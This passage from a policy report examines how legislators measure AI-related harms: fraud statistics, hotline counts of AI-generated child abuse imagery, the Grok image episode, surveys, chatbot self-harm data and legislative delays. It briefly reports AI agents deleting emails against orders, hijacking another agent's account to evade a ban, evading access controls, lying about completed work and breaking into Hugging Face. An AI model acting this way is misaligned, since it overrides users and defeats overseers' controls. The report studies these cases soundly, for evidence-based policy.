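Sceptics, including Verizon and other security analysts cited by Mengesha and colleagues, argue that criminals mostly use AI to automate and speed up known techniques. The analysts were writing about cyberattacks, but the argument could also apply to scams. The FBI observes that people have manipulated video and audio for decades, but that AI has made convincing fakes much easier to produce.

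The FBI's yearly totals give the sceptics some support:

| Year | Reported losses | Increase on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Losses were already growing quickly before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and their percentage growth has been slower since. But the dollar increases in 2024 and 2025 were the largest, at more than $4 billion each, and nobody knows how much losses would have grown without AI. The $893 million in losses from complaints that mention AI equals about a fifth of the 2025 increase. AI could have contributed at most that share if complaints mentioned it every time it was used, but they almost certainly do not.

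AI could also replace scammers' labour without adding victims. The FBI reports that criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams and force trafficked people to work on them. If software wrote the messages these workers now write, AI-related complaints could rise steeply while total complaints stayed the same. If the groups instead used the software to contact many more people, total complaints would probably rise too. A complaint that mentions AI would look the same in either case, but the FBI's statement that AI lets scammers quickly generate thousands of different conversations suggests the second.

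An increase in a common harm, such as fraud, is harder to trace to its cause than a distinctive new injury, as regulators found with rofecoxib. Better evidence would have to show how many people scammers contacted, how many of them paid, and whether those numbers changed when the scammers adopted AI. The scammers' own records could contain all of this. The FBI's secret access to the Hive ransomware group's network let it compare the attacks that took place with those that were reported, and seized records from a scam operation might allow a similar comparison.

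Investigators could also check for AI themselves instead of relying on victims to recognise it. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI's Operation Level Up has identified and notified more than 8,000 people who were falling for cryptocurrency investment fraud. If those people agreed to share their messages and videos, specialists could estimate how often AI was involved and how often the victim had noticed. This would give a first estimate of *q* for this kind of fraud, although some AI-written text would still be impossible to identify.

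Some laws would be useful whether AI has increased fraud or only replaced older methods. A rule that helps banks freeze suspicious transfers protects victims whether a person or a program wrote the messages. The usefulness of restricting voice-cloning tools depends much more on which is true, because if AI has only replaced older methods, scammers who lose access to it can go back to them.

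## Synthetic sexual abuse imagery in hotline and platform reports

Counts of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) have three advantages over counts of fraud. Trained staff look at many of the files, US companies must report what they find, and hotlines began counting AI-generated material in 2023, whereas the FBI's first count of AI-related complaints covered 2025. But more than a million of the AI-related reports filed in the United States in 2025 involved no AI-generated images. A Senate press release cited a half-year total inflated by such reports before anyone outside the reporting system knew this.

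### Two hotlines and what they count

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, has run the CyberTipline, a reporting service, since 1998. Since 2024, US companies have had to report the online enticement and sex trafficking of children to it, as well as child sexual abuse material. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for 2025. The public filed only about 170,000 of them, and five companies filed more than three-quarters. A change in the law or in how one company reports can therefore move the national total. For example, reports of child sex trafficking more than quadrupled in 2025, and NCMEC attributes much of the rise to the new duty to report it.

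The UK-based Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) takes reports from the public, and its analysts also search for material. They confirmed CSAM in 312,030 reports in 2025, 7 percent more than in 2024, according to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026). The IWF's AI figures are much smaller than NCMEC's, but an analyst has assessed every image and video they include.

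People share the same pictures repeatedly, so neither organisation's totals show how many children or offenders are involved. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique.

### Amazon's million reports

NCMEC began tracking reports connected with generative AI in January 2023. It received 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. These figures count reports rather than AI-generated abuse images, so the more than 300-fold increase over two years does not show that the number of images grew by the same factor.

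About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which was gathering images and videos from the public web to train AI models. Its software compared them with a database of known abuse images of real children, and Amazon removed every match before training and reported it to NCMEC. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that none of the reports was of AI-generated material (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, The Star's 2026 reprint of Bloomberg's investigation).

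The confusion began with the reporting form, which had a single checkbox for generative AI. A company might tick it because a user had made or tried to make an abuse image with AI, or because a suspected image had turned up in training data. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn describes the consequences in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. She and her colleagues had pointed out the ambiguity in May 2025, after interviewing NCMEC staff that February. Companies can explain what they mean in a free-text box, but Amazon's reports contained almost no detail and did not include the files.

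| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The New York Times reports 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet" |
| July 22, 2025 | Two senators announce a bill and cite nearly half a million reports |
| September 4, 2025 | NCMEC publishes its half-year figures |
| January 29, 2026 | Bloomberg reveals what Amazon's reports were |
| March 2, 2026 | A Senate committee chair cites 440,419 AI-related reports for the same six months |
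| April 22, 2026 | Amazon tells the Senate that it has retracted nearly all its reports |

The New York Times corrected its article after a day, but only to say that the total included attempts to create images as well as finished ones, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. In September, NCMEC released half-year figures for the first time so that the public would not have to wait for the annual total (NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025)). The earlier release gave a misunderstood number more publicity, although quicker publication would normally help legislators.

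In *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Senator Cornyn's office, 2025), the bill's sponsors used the number as evidence that AI-generated material had "proliferated at an alarming rate". Their bill would encourage AI developers to check training data for known abuse images, as Amazon was already doing. The mistake probably had little effect on the bill's contents, because the sponsors also relied on a Stanford study that found more than 3,000 likely abuse images in a widely used set of training data. But if the bill led more companies to check their data and the form stayed the same, their reports would inflate the AI total again.

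Bloomberg's article appeared 191 days after the press release. Even after that, a letter from the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee (Grassley, 2026) still repeated NCMEC's old half-year total and its December testimony that AI-related cases were "skyrocketing". The letter does cite the Bloomberg article, but for its warning about abuse images in training data.

The first correction was also incomplete. Pfefferkorn initially took all of Amazon's matches to be real abuse images, then added a day later that many might not be. Nine months after the senators' press release, Amazon (2026) wrote to Grassley that its staff had reviewed the 1,098,047 matches and found 99.60 percent of them false. It confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

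Amazon would have exposed the false matches by checking 100 randomly chosen matches, since on average less than one would have been a real abuse image. NCMEC could not do this without the files, but it could see that something had changed, because reports from Amazon's AI unit rose from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said her team had told Amazon clearly that nobody could act on the reports. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned about the false matches only in January 2026.

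Amazon said it had deliberately set its software to flag too much rather than too little. Companies have good reason to do this, since missing CSAM can bring penalties and disgrace, while over-reporting usually has few consequences for them. By contrast, fear of lawsuits discourages companies from reporting to AI incident collections.

### What was left without Amazon

Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM and that reports of it were very low in volume. She relied partly on McNulty's remark to Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". NCMEC's breakdown for the full year makes that conclusion hard to maintain:

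| What the AI-related reports of 2025 concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's matches in training data | 1.1 million |
| Users applying AI to an existing abuse file | more than 145,000 |
| A connection with AI that the company did not explain | more than 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images | more than 30,000 |
| Other companies' finds in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse images | more than 7,000 |
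| Other exploitation involving AI, such as through chat | more than 3,000 |

NCMEC combines three groups of reports to count more than 182,000 involving people who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI abuse images. Only about 7,000 of those clearly concern a finished image. The 182,000 figure is a better guide to how many attempts companies notice, and the 7,000 figure to how many succeed, although the 133,000 unexplained reports could change either.

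Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC received roughly 400,000 AI-related reports in 2025, up from between about 36,000 and 67,000 in 2024. The 2024 figure is a range because Amazon's AI unit filed 30,759 reports that year and it is unclear how many were marked as AI-related. AI-related reports from everyone else therefore grew roughly sixfold to elevenfold in a year.

Abuse may not have grown as fast as the number of reports. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). If most of them were marked as involving AI-generated files, one company accounts for about a third of the 400,000. The earlier rise from 4,700 to 67,000 is also doubtful, because the form had no option for marking files as AI-generated until October 2023.

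Readers could have found a real increase in the July 2025 figures by setting aside Amazon's reports. The New York Times had reported that Amazon submitted 380,000 of the 485,000 reports, which left 105,000 from everyone else in six months. All companies together had submitted 67,000 in all of 2024. Even without Amazon's 2025 reports, the yearly rate had at least tripled, which was reason enough to investigate, but this rise was much smaller than the fourteenfold increase in the headline figures.

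### AI images that companies did not mark

Companies also left a lot of AI-generated material unmarked. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos in the reports as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them had marked just over 11,000. A legislator who relied on the companies' labels would have missed more than nine in ten of these files. Amazon's false matches presumably did not affect this comparison, because Amazon sent no files.

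US law does not specify what information a report must contain, so a company need not say whether an image is synthetic. If software flagged the file and no employee looked at it, the company may not know. NCMEC considers labeling synthetic images critical for police, who have to decide which cases are most urgent. An investigator who mistakes a wholly synthetic image for a photograph may search for a child who does not exist, while an AI-altered picture of a real child involves someone who needs protection.

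The reports have begun to improve. In August 2026 NCMEC told Grassley that Amazon, xAI and six other platforms had taken "substantive measures" to correct their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). NCMEC is also redesigning its reporting system over several years so that companies can be more specific, though it told Pfefferkorn that the quality of the reports will always depend on what companies choose to disclose. These changes will make the 2026 figures more useful to police but harder to compare with 2025's.

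### How the choice of measure changes the trend

In January 2026 the IWF announced that the AI-generated abuse videos it found had risen from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, an increase of 26,362 percent. In March, IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) put the rise in all AI-generated images and videos at 14 percent. Both figures are right, because still images fell while videos rose:

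| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI-generated images and videos | about 7,000 | 8,029 | +14% |
| AI-generated still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | −34% |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265-fold |

The 2024 totals are derived from the two-year total of 15,036 in IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Reports rose much faster than images because a report can contain one picture or a large collection. The average fell from about 36 items per report to 16, so a few large collections in 2024 may explain why the image total grew so little in 2025.

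The increase in videos looks enormous partly because it started from almost nothing. The Christian Institute's *AI-made videos of child sex abuse rocket online* (2025) reported that the IWF found 2 videos in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025. Subtracting these from the yearly totals leaves 11 for the second half of 2024 and about 2,160 for the second half of 2025. Most of the surge therefore happened around the start of 2025, a year in which several video models became freely available. By the second half of 2025, growth had slowed to about 70 percent in six months. At that rate the number still doubles about every eight months, but this is much slower than the 265-fold rise in the yearly total, which would have led to more than 900,000 videos in 2026 if repeated.

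The fall in still images did not last. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images as CSAM in the first half of 2026. That was 40 percent more than in all of 2025 by Pandey's figures, or 38 percent more than the 4,586 in the IWF's annual data. The six-month average was about 3,500 in 2024 and 2,300 in 2025. An analyst who judged the problem by still images at the end of 2025 would have thought it was shrinking, just before the count reached a record. The 2026 figure excludes videos, so it cannot show whether they kept rising.

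The IWF published this figure about three months after the period ended, without waiting for a full year of data as the FBI does.

### Search effort and realism

The IWF cautions that its totals depend on what the public reports and on where its analysts look. If analysts spent twice as long on sites where AI material is common, they would find more of it even if the amount online had not changed. A better measure would be finds per hour of searching, similar to the catch per hour of fishing that biologists use to estimate fish stocks. Analysts would still search where they expected to find the most, however.

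Two other counts do not depend on the analysts' searches, and both have risen. The charity that runs Stop It Now, a UK helpline for people worried about their own behaviour, reported in January 2026 that the number of callers who said they used AI to view or create abuse images had doubled in a year. Report Remove, a service for children who want sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of images that the children believed were faked in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software, and publicity may have encouraged more people to contact either service. But three rising counts are harder to explain by a change in where IWF analysts searched.

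UK law treats a realistic synthetic image like a photograph but puts cartoons and other obviously artificial pictures in a separate category of prohibited images. As AI output improves, more of it qualifies as realistic, which raises the main count, but more of it also passes for real photographs, which lowers the count. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that its analysts used to recognise many AI images by their polished look, but in 2025 they saw more that were grainy and badly lit. They often know a picture is synthetic only because they recognise the victim from older material.

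Even if analysts rarely misclassified images, the official count of AI-generated ones could be much too low. The IWF classed 449,298 images as CSAM in 2025, and 1 percent of them as AI-generated. If one in every 100 of the remaining images was also synthetic, the true number of AI images would be almost double the official one. A fall in the recognition rate could also hide growth. If the number of AI images doubled while the share that analysts recognised fell from 80 to 40 percent, the count would stay the same.

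### Adult victims and the Grok episode

No equivalent count exists for adults. US companies have no duty to report sexual images of adults to NCMEC, the IWF deals only with children, and NCMEC's removal service accepts only images taken before the person turned 18. An adult can complain to the platform, the police or a charity such as the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline, but each receives different cases. Some Americans complain to the FBI, but its extortion figures include much that doesn't involve sexual images.

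The largest known episode came to light because the images were public. In late December 2025, the social network X made it easier for users to have Grok alter photographs that others had posted. Users soon produced sexualised pictures of women, and sometimes of children, which Grok posted publicly on X. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in early January 2026.

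The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from December 29, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It classified a random sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated to the 4.6 million that Grok had posted. The New York Times estimated about 1.8 million over nine days, counting only images of women. Neither estimate measures the number of victims, since one woman could appear in hundreds of images and some users had asked for pictures of themselves. The 23,000 images are also not comparable with the IWF's figures, because a sexualised picture of a child does not always meet the legal definition of CSAM.

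Regulators found out within days, mainly from news coverage and public complaints. French ministers referred the matter to prosecutors on January 2, and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5. Later that week, the IWF said its analysts had found criminal images of girls that appeared to come from Grok. X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and restricted it further the following week. The 3 million estimate appeared on January 22, after the peak of the abuse.

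No legislature could have passed a new law in those 11 days, however good the reporting was. Only X or an agency with existing powers could have acted in time. Official statistics would have come far too late to help the children involved, because NCMEC's yearly total for 2026 is not due until 2027.

xAI's 135,000 reports in 2025 suggest that many of its users were already trying to misuse its tools. More than 90 percent of those reports initially lacked the user information that police needed, and xAI sent it only after NCMEC complained to X's management. NCMEC gave the Senate these details only in March 2026, two months after the images of women and children had spread across X. Quarterly totals for each company, with a note of what the reports concerned, would have given legislators a chance in 2025 to ask xAI about its safeguards.

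### A true warning and a false alarm

The hotlines gave an early warning about AI-generated CSAM in 2023, but it involved small numbers. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that the organisation's analysts saw the first such images that spring and that it published its first research on them in October. That is a detection lag of about six months, compared with at least four years for cloned voices. The IWF had an advantage over fraud agencies because its staff already examined abuse images every day and could tell when something new appeared.

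The 2023 warning was enough, without a total, for a legislator to check whether criminal law covered synthetic images, which in some EU countries it still does not. The 2025 false alarm was about scale, which matters more when a government decides how many investigators to hire or which companies to regulate first. A legislator who had used the 1.5 million reports to decide which company's models were most dangerous would have started with Amazon, which knew of no case in which its models had generated CSAM. NCMEC had identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated CSAM by the end of 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. Those cases are a small part of the harm, but a legislator can learn more from them about whom to protect than from the 1.5 million reports.

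## Surveys, company usage data and active searching as earlier sources

A teenager who finds a fake nude picture of herself and tells nobody will not appear in hotline figures, but she may mention it in an anonymous survey. Companies can measure harms their users never report, and researchers can search public posts for signs of harm or test a model before its release. Whether legislators learn of a harm sooner from these sources depends largely on how common the harm already is and who controls the data.

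### Surveys of victims

Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in September and October 2024. It asked whether, as far as they knew, anyone had "ever used technology to create deepfake nudes" of them. Six percent said yes, both in the whole sample and among the 724 under 18, according to Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025).

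The United States has about 21 million people aged 13 to 17, so 6 percent of them would be roughly 1.3 million. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had identified just over 275 victims of AI-generated CSAM. The figures measure different things, since a fake nude is not always CSAM and NCMEC can identify only children whose pictures reach it. But even if nine in ten of the teenagers who said yes were mistaken, there would still be more than 400 times as many victims as NCMEC had identified.

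The survey also shows why so few cases reach the authorities. Thorn asked the 82 victims what they had done, and asked everyone else what they would do:

| Response | Expected by non-victims | Actual, among victims |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a parent or trusted relative | 62% | 34% |
| Report the person to the app or platform | 57% | 35% |
| Report the person to the police | 53% | 21% |
| Ignore it | 11% | 23% |

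A legislator who assumed that victims report to the police as often as other young people expect to would overestimate police reports by a factor of two and a half. Because the 21 percent is based on only 82 victims, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 30 percent.

IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* describes under-18s in the UK who report sexual images of themselves and say the images are fake. The Report Remove service received 397 such reports in 2025. The UK has about 5 million people aged 12 to 17, so if just one in 100 had been a victim that year, there would have been 50,000 cases, and fewer than 1 percent would have reached the service.

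UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, published a larger estimate in February 2026. Household surveys in 11 countries suggested that at least 1.2 million children had had their pictures turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year, including up to one child in 25 in some countries. Asking about the past year makes change easier to see than asking whether something has ever happened, because a lifetime total still includes old cases after the harm has declined.

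Adult victims' complaints are divided among platforms, the police and charities' helplines, so a survey may be the best source of an overall figure. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) describes a study, led by RMIT University in Melbourne, of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Seven percent said that since they turned 18, someone had made an intimate AI image of them without consent, shared one or threatened to release one.

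### Why surveys rarely detect a new harm

In the RMIT study, 10.2 percent of men and 3.8 percent of women said they had experienced this abuse, although women described worse effects. In Thorn's survey, 10 percent of boys aged 13 and 14 said they were victims, compared with 4 percent of girls. These results are surprising, because of the 24 young people who admitted to Thorn that they had made such pictures, 74 percent had made them of females. The RMIT study counted threats, which men may receive more often. Some respondents may also have misunderstood the question or answered carelessly.

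Careless answers matter most when a harm is rare. If a share *p* of people are victims and a share *f* of everyone else wrongly says yes, the survey will find

measured share = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Suppose *f* is 3 percent. If a survey finds that 6 percent of teenagers are affected, the true figure is about 3.1 percent, so the survey result is about twice as high as it should be. If only one teenager in 1,000 is affected, the same survey would find 3.1 percent, which is 31 times too high.

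Surveys are also likely to undercount victims. Victims may not know that a picture exists, and 27 percent of the people who admitted making one said they had never shared it. Thorn recruited minors through their parents or carers, who had to consent, and UNICEF surveyed a parent or carer as well as a child. Children with the most to fear at home may be missing from such samples or unwilling to answer honestly.

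Surveys of rare harms are also expensive, because they need many respondents. If one person in 1,000 is a victim, a survey of 1,200 people will include about one victim on average, and nearly a third of such surveys will include none. Finding 100 victims would take about 100,000 respondents. Even for a harm that affects 6 percent of teenagers, a rise to 8 percent in a second survey of Thorn's size could easily be due to chance.

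Surveys can reach more cases by asking people about their friends. In a 2023 survey of 1,040 children aged 9 to 17, Thorn (2024) found that about one in ten knew of friends or classmates who had used AI to make nude pictures of other children. Asking about friends can detect a harm sooner because each child answers for dozens of others, but it also picks up rumours, and a whole class may know about the same picture. In the 2024 survey, 7 percent knew someone who had made a fake nude of another minor, while only 2 percent admitted making one of anyone.

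Surveys would help less with AI-enabled scams. They can find victims who never complained, but those victims may not know whether a voice was synthetic. Asking whether the caller sounded like a relative would produce more reliable answers than asking whether the caller used AI. The older fraud surveys that supply the reporting rates offer no data on these scams, because Anderson's last one dates from 2017, before the first known voice-clone fraud.

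### Estimating self-harm conversations from usage data

A company that runs a chatbot can look for signs of harm in its users' conversations without waiting for a victim to come forward. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on October 27, estimated that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy (2025) pointed out that, with more than 800 million weekly users, this meant over a million people a week. By then, news-based collections had recorded only a handful of individual cases.

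Mengesha and colleagues used this percentage to estimate how often US users sought support over suicide or self-harm from any chatbot, and how often the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. They worked in four steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and filled in missing months by assuming steady growth.
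2. They kept the 18 percent of users who were in the United States, then added users of other chatbots by assuming that ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell from about 75 to 60 percent, was also its share of users. This gave 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. They multiplied the weekly users by 0.15 percent and added up the results for each year.
4. They multiplied the conversations by the share of responses that fell short: 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

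For January 2024, the first three steps give 140 million × 0.18 / 0.75 ≈ 34 million users, and 34 million × 0.0015 ≈ 50,000 conversations a week. The yearly totals are:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | Almost halved |

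The total number of bad responses rose while their share fell because use grew faster than the responses improved. A chatbot that is half as likely to respond badly will still produce more bad responses if three times as many people confide in it. A legislator concerned with product safety would look at the share, and one planning crisis services would look at the total.

Yearly totals also don't show what happened within 2025. The same inputs imply about 290,000 harmful responses in January, 650,000 in July and 125,000 in December. By this estimate, the problem shrank by four-fifths from July to December, yet comparing only the two yearly totals would suggest it was still growing. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect such reversals.

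### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The figure of 0.15 percent, which OpenAI published only once, applied throughout both years.
- Users in the United States, and users of other chatbots, raised suicide as often as ChatGPT's users worldwide.
- Web traffic reflected the number of people using each chatbot, and few people used more than one.
- Each person had one such conversation a week.
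- Other companies' chatbots responded as well as ChatGPT did and improved at the same time.
- Responses in OpenAI's tests resembled responses in ordinary conversations.

The last assumption is especially doubtful because OpenAI chose test cases that were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the test cases, there would have been 240,000 harmful responses in 2024 instead of 2.4 million. The trend would still hold if the tests exaggerated the problem equally in both years.

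The size of the improvement is uncertain too. A fall from 60 to 8 percent would imply that harmful responses became 87 percent less common. But clinicians who compared the new model with the earlier GPT-4o on difficult conversations found only 52 percent fewer undesired answers. If that figure is right, the harmful share fell from 60 to about 29 percent, and there were about 450,000 harmful responses in December 2025, more than in January. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

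Software also makes mistakes when it looks for something rare. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those users would make up a third of the 0.15 percent. The figure also may not apply to other chatbots. Google had published no equivalent for Gemini by May 2026, and chatbots that play characters are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with them. After allowing for rough margins of error, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59 percent probability that use had risen while the harmful share had fallen.

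Even a perfect count of harmful responses would not show how many people were injured. Some users who received a bad answer were probably never going to act on it, and one bad answer may have contributed to a death.

### Who decides when the figures come out

OpenAI published its figure when it announced that a model update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. It could probably have published something earlier, because it described its measures of suicide and self-harm as "longstanding". It had announced new protections for teenagers and people in crisis on September 2, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). That was eight weeks before it published the figure showing how many people might need them.

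OpenAI gave no earlier percentages, and it warns that later ones may not be comparable because its methods will change. A legislature could address both problems by requiring large chatbot companies to publish the figure every quarter, using a fixed definition. This would be fairly cheap for a company that already measures it.

The main objection is privacy. To produce the figure, software has to examine some of people's most personal conversations, and users who know this may stop asking for help or switch to a chatbot that nobody monitors. A regulator could avoid collecting the conversations itself by asking companies only for totals, as the FDA's Sentinel System does with medical records. But it would then have to trust the companies' software, unless independent auditors could check a sample of conversations with the names removed.

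### Searching public posts for misbehaving AI

Outsiders can sometimes find evidence without a company's help. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for posts in which users complained that an AI system had deceived them or ignored their instructions. They collected only posts with an image or a link to a chatbot conversation, so they had some evidence to examine. Language models then removed irrelevant posts and scored the rest from 0 to 9. The researchers merged reports of the same event.

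| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected, October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first check | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

In one incident, an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, an agent that had lost permission to post in a discussion group took over a second agent's account to keep posting. The AI Incident Database had recorded only a small fraction of the incidents.

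The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, doubling about every seven weeks. The number of posts that passed the first check rose only 1.7-fold, so a general increase in complaints does not explain the rise. But several companies released new agents during those months, and more people may have been using agents. They may also have become better at documenting what went wrong. Without knowing how many tasks the agents performed, nobody can tell whether each agent was becoming less reliable.

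The total also depends on the threshold the researchers chose. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. Screenshots can be fake, and an agent that deletes the wrong file may simply have misunderstood its instructions. But the scoring was reasonably consistent. On 52 test posts, the chosen model agreed with the two human reviewers' joint scores slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other.

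This kind of search could run continuously and raise an alarm within minutes. It would miss people who do not use X, employees who are not allowed to share their work and anyone who fails to notice the problem. It would also find few victims of fake nude pictures, because they have strong reasons not to post the evidence. The researchers removed usernames and used only posts people had chosen to make public. But someone who complains to followers on X has not necessarily agreed to appear in a government database, and a screenshot may include other people's messages.

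### Testing models before anyone is hurt

Testing can provide evidence before anyone is harmed. In November 2025 the UK government announced plans to let approved AI developers and child-protection bodies test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. Without legal permission, testers who showed that a safeguard fails could be committing a crime, because the test itself would produce illegal material.

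A successful test proves that a harm is possible, but not that it is happening. The number of abuse images a model produces depends on two things:

images produced = attempts × share of attempts that succeed.

Testers can estimate the share of attempts that succeed, provided their requests resemble those of real offenders, but not the number of attempts. A model that produces an illegal image in 20 of 100 tests may produce 20 such images a year or 200,000, depending on how often offenders try. NCMEC's reports show some of the attempts that companies notice, but not how easily a determined offender could succeed.

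Safety tests are easy to confuse with cases of actual harm. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had mishandled self-harm in 2025, three of the 12 matching entries were reports of tests by researchers. A legislator who counted those three as cases would overstate the number of victims.

Tests can also wrongly predict what a model will do in ordinary use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list criticisms of experiments on deceptive AI: the situations may be artificial, the instructions may encourage bad behaviour, and a model may act differently if it detects a test. In their search, they confirmed that some behaviour seen in the laboratory, such as lying to users about completed work, also happened in real use. They found no cases of models deliberately underperforming, possibly because that behaviour makes sense only in a test.

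Evidence that a harm is possible is enough for some laws. A legislature could require companies to fix a model that produces CSAM in tests, no matter how few people have tried to misuse it, but could not use that result to decide how many police officers to hire. Testing works best on models that a company controls, since users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model after it passes.

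### What legislators could have known, and when

| Source | Period covered | Published | What it could have told a legislator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey about classmates | 2023 | August 2024 | Fake nudes were already familiar to about one child in ten |
| Survey of young victims | Up to autumn 2024 | March 2025 | About 6% had been victims, and most had not told the police |
| ChatGPT usage data | A typical week in 2025 | October 2025 | More than a million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning |
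| Household surveys in 11 countries | The previous year | February 2026 | At least 1.2 million children were affected |
| Search of posts on X | October 2025 to March 2026 | 2026 | Agents were getting around restrictions in real use |
| Survey of adults | Since turning 18 | November 2026 | About 7% had experienced AI image abuse |

For synthetic sexual images, the surveys came after the first warning. IWF analysts saw AI-generated CSAM in spring 2023, more than a year before Thorn published its survey about classmates. But the surveys gave a better idea of scale than the hotline totals. When two US senators cited the inflated hotline total in July 2025, Thorn's survey of victims had been available for four months.

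In 2024, news outlets reported individual deaths involving chatbots and self-harm, so the danger was already known when OpenAI published its usage data. The data showed how many people might be exposed to that danger, and would have shown this much earlier if OpenAI had published them when it first had them.

The search of X came closest to an early warning. Its data ended on March 12, 2026, almost four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It found nothing as serious as that attack, and the incident with the highest score involved an agent that publicly shamed a programmer for rejecting its code. But it did find agents evading access controls, which would have been a good reason to make such near misses reportable in California before the summer.

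## What evidence prompted past AI laws, and how long they took

Most of the laws below came years after the first public case, while two regulators acted within weeks using powers they already had. The usual delay is probably longer than in these cases, because they exclude harms that never led to a law.

| Measure | First known case | First count | Bill or amendment | Enacted or decided | In force | Total lag |
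|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's deepfake law | Late 2017 | September 2019, by a company | January 2019 | March 2019 | July 2019 | 19 months |
| US Take It Down Act, criminal ban | Late 2017 | September 2019 | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2025 | 89 months |
| US Take It Down Act, platform duties | Late 2017 | September 2019 | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2026 | 101 months |
| UK offence of creating intimate deepfakes of adults | Late 2017 | September 2019 | February 2025 | June 2025 | February 2026 | 98 months |
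| UK offence on tools for making CSAM | March 2023 | October 2023 | February 2025 | April 2026 | No start date in the official text | 37 months to enactment |
| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | February 2024 | October 2025, by OpenAI | January 2025 | October 2025 | January 2026 | 22 months |
| UK refunds for payment scams | By September 2016 | November 2017 | July 2022 | June 2023 | October 2024 | 97 months |
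| FCC ruling on AI voices in robocalls | January 21, 2024 | None | Not needed | February 8, 2024 | February 8, 2024 | 18 days |
| Ofcom's investigation of X over Grok | Late December 2025 | January 2026, by a researcher | Not needed | January 12, 2026 | Not applicable | About 2 weeks |

### Sexual deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

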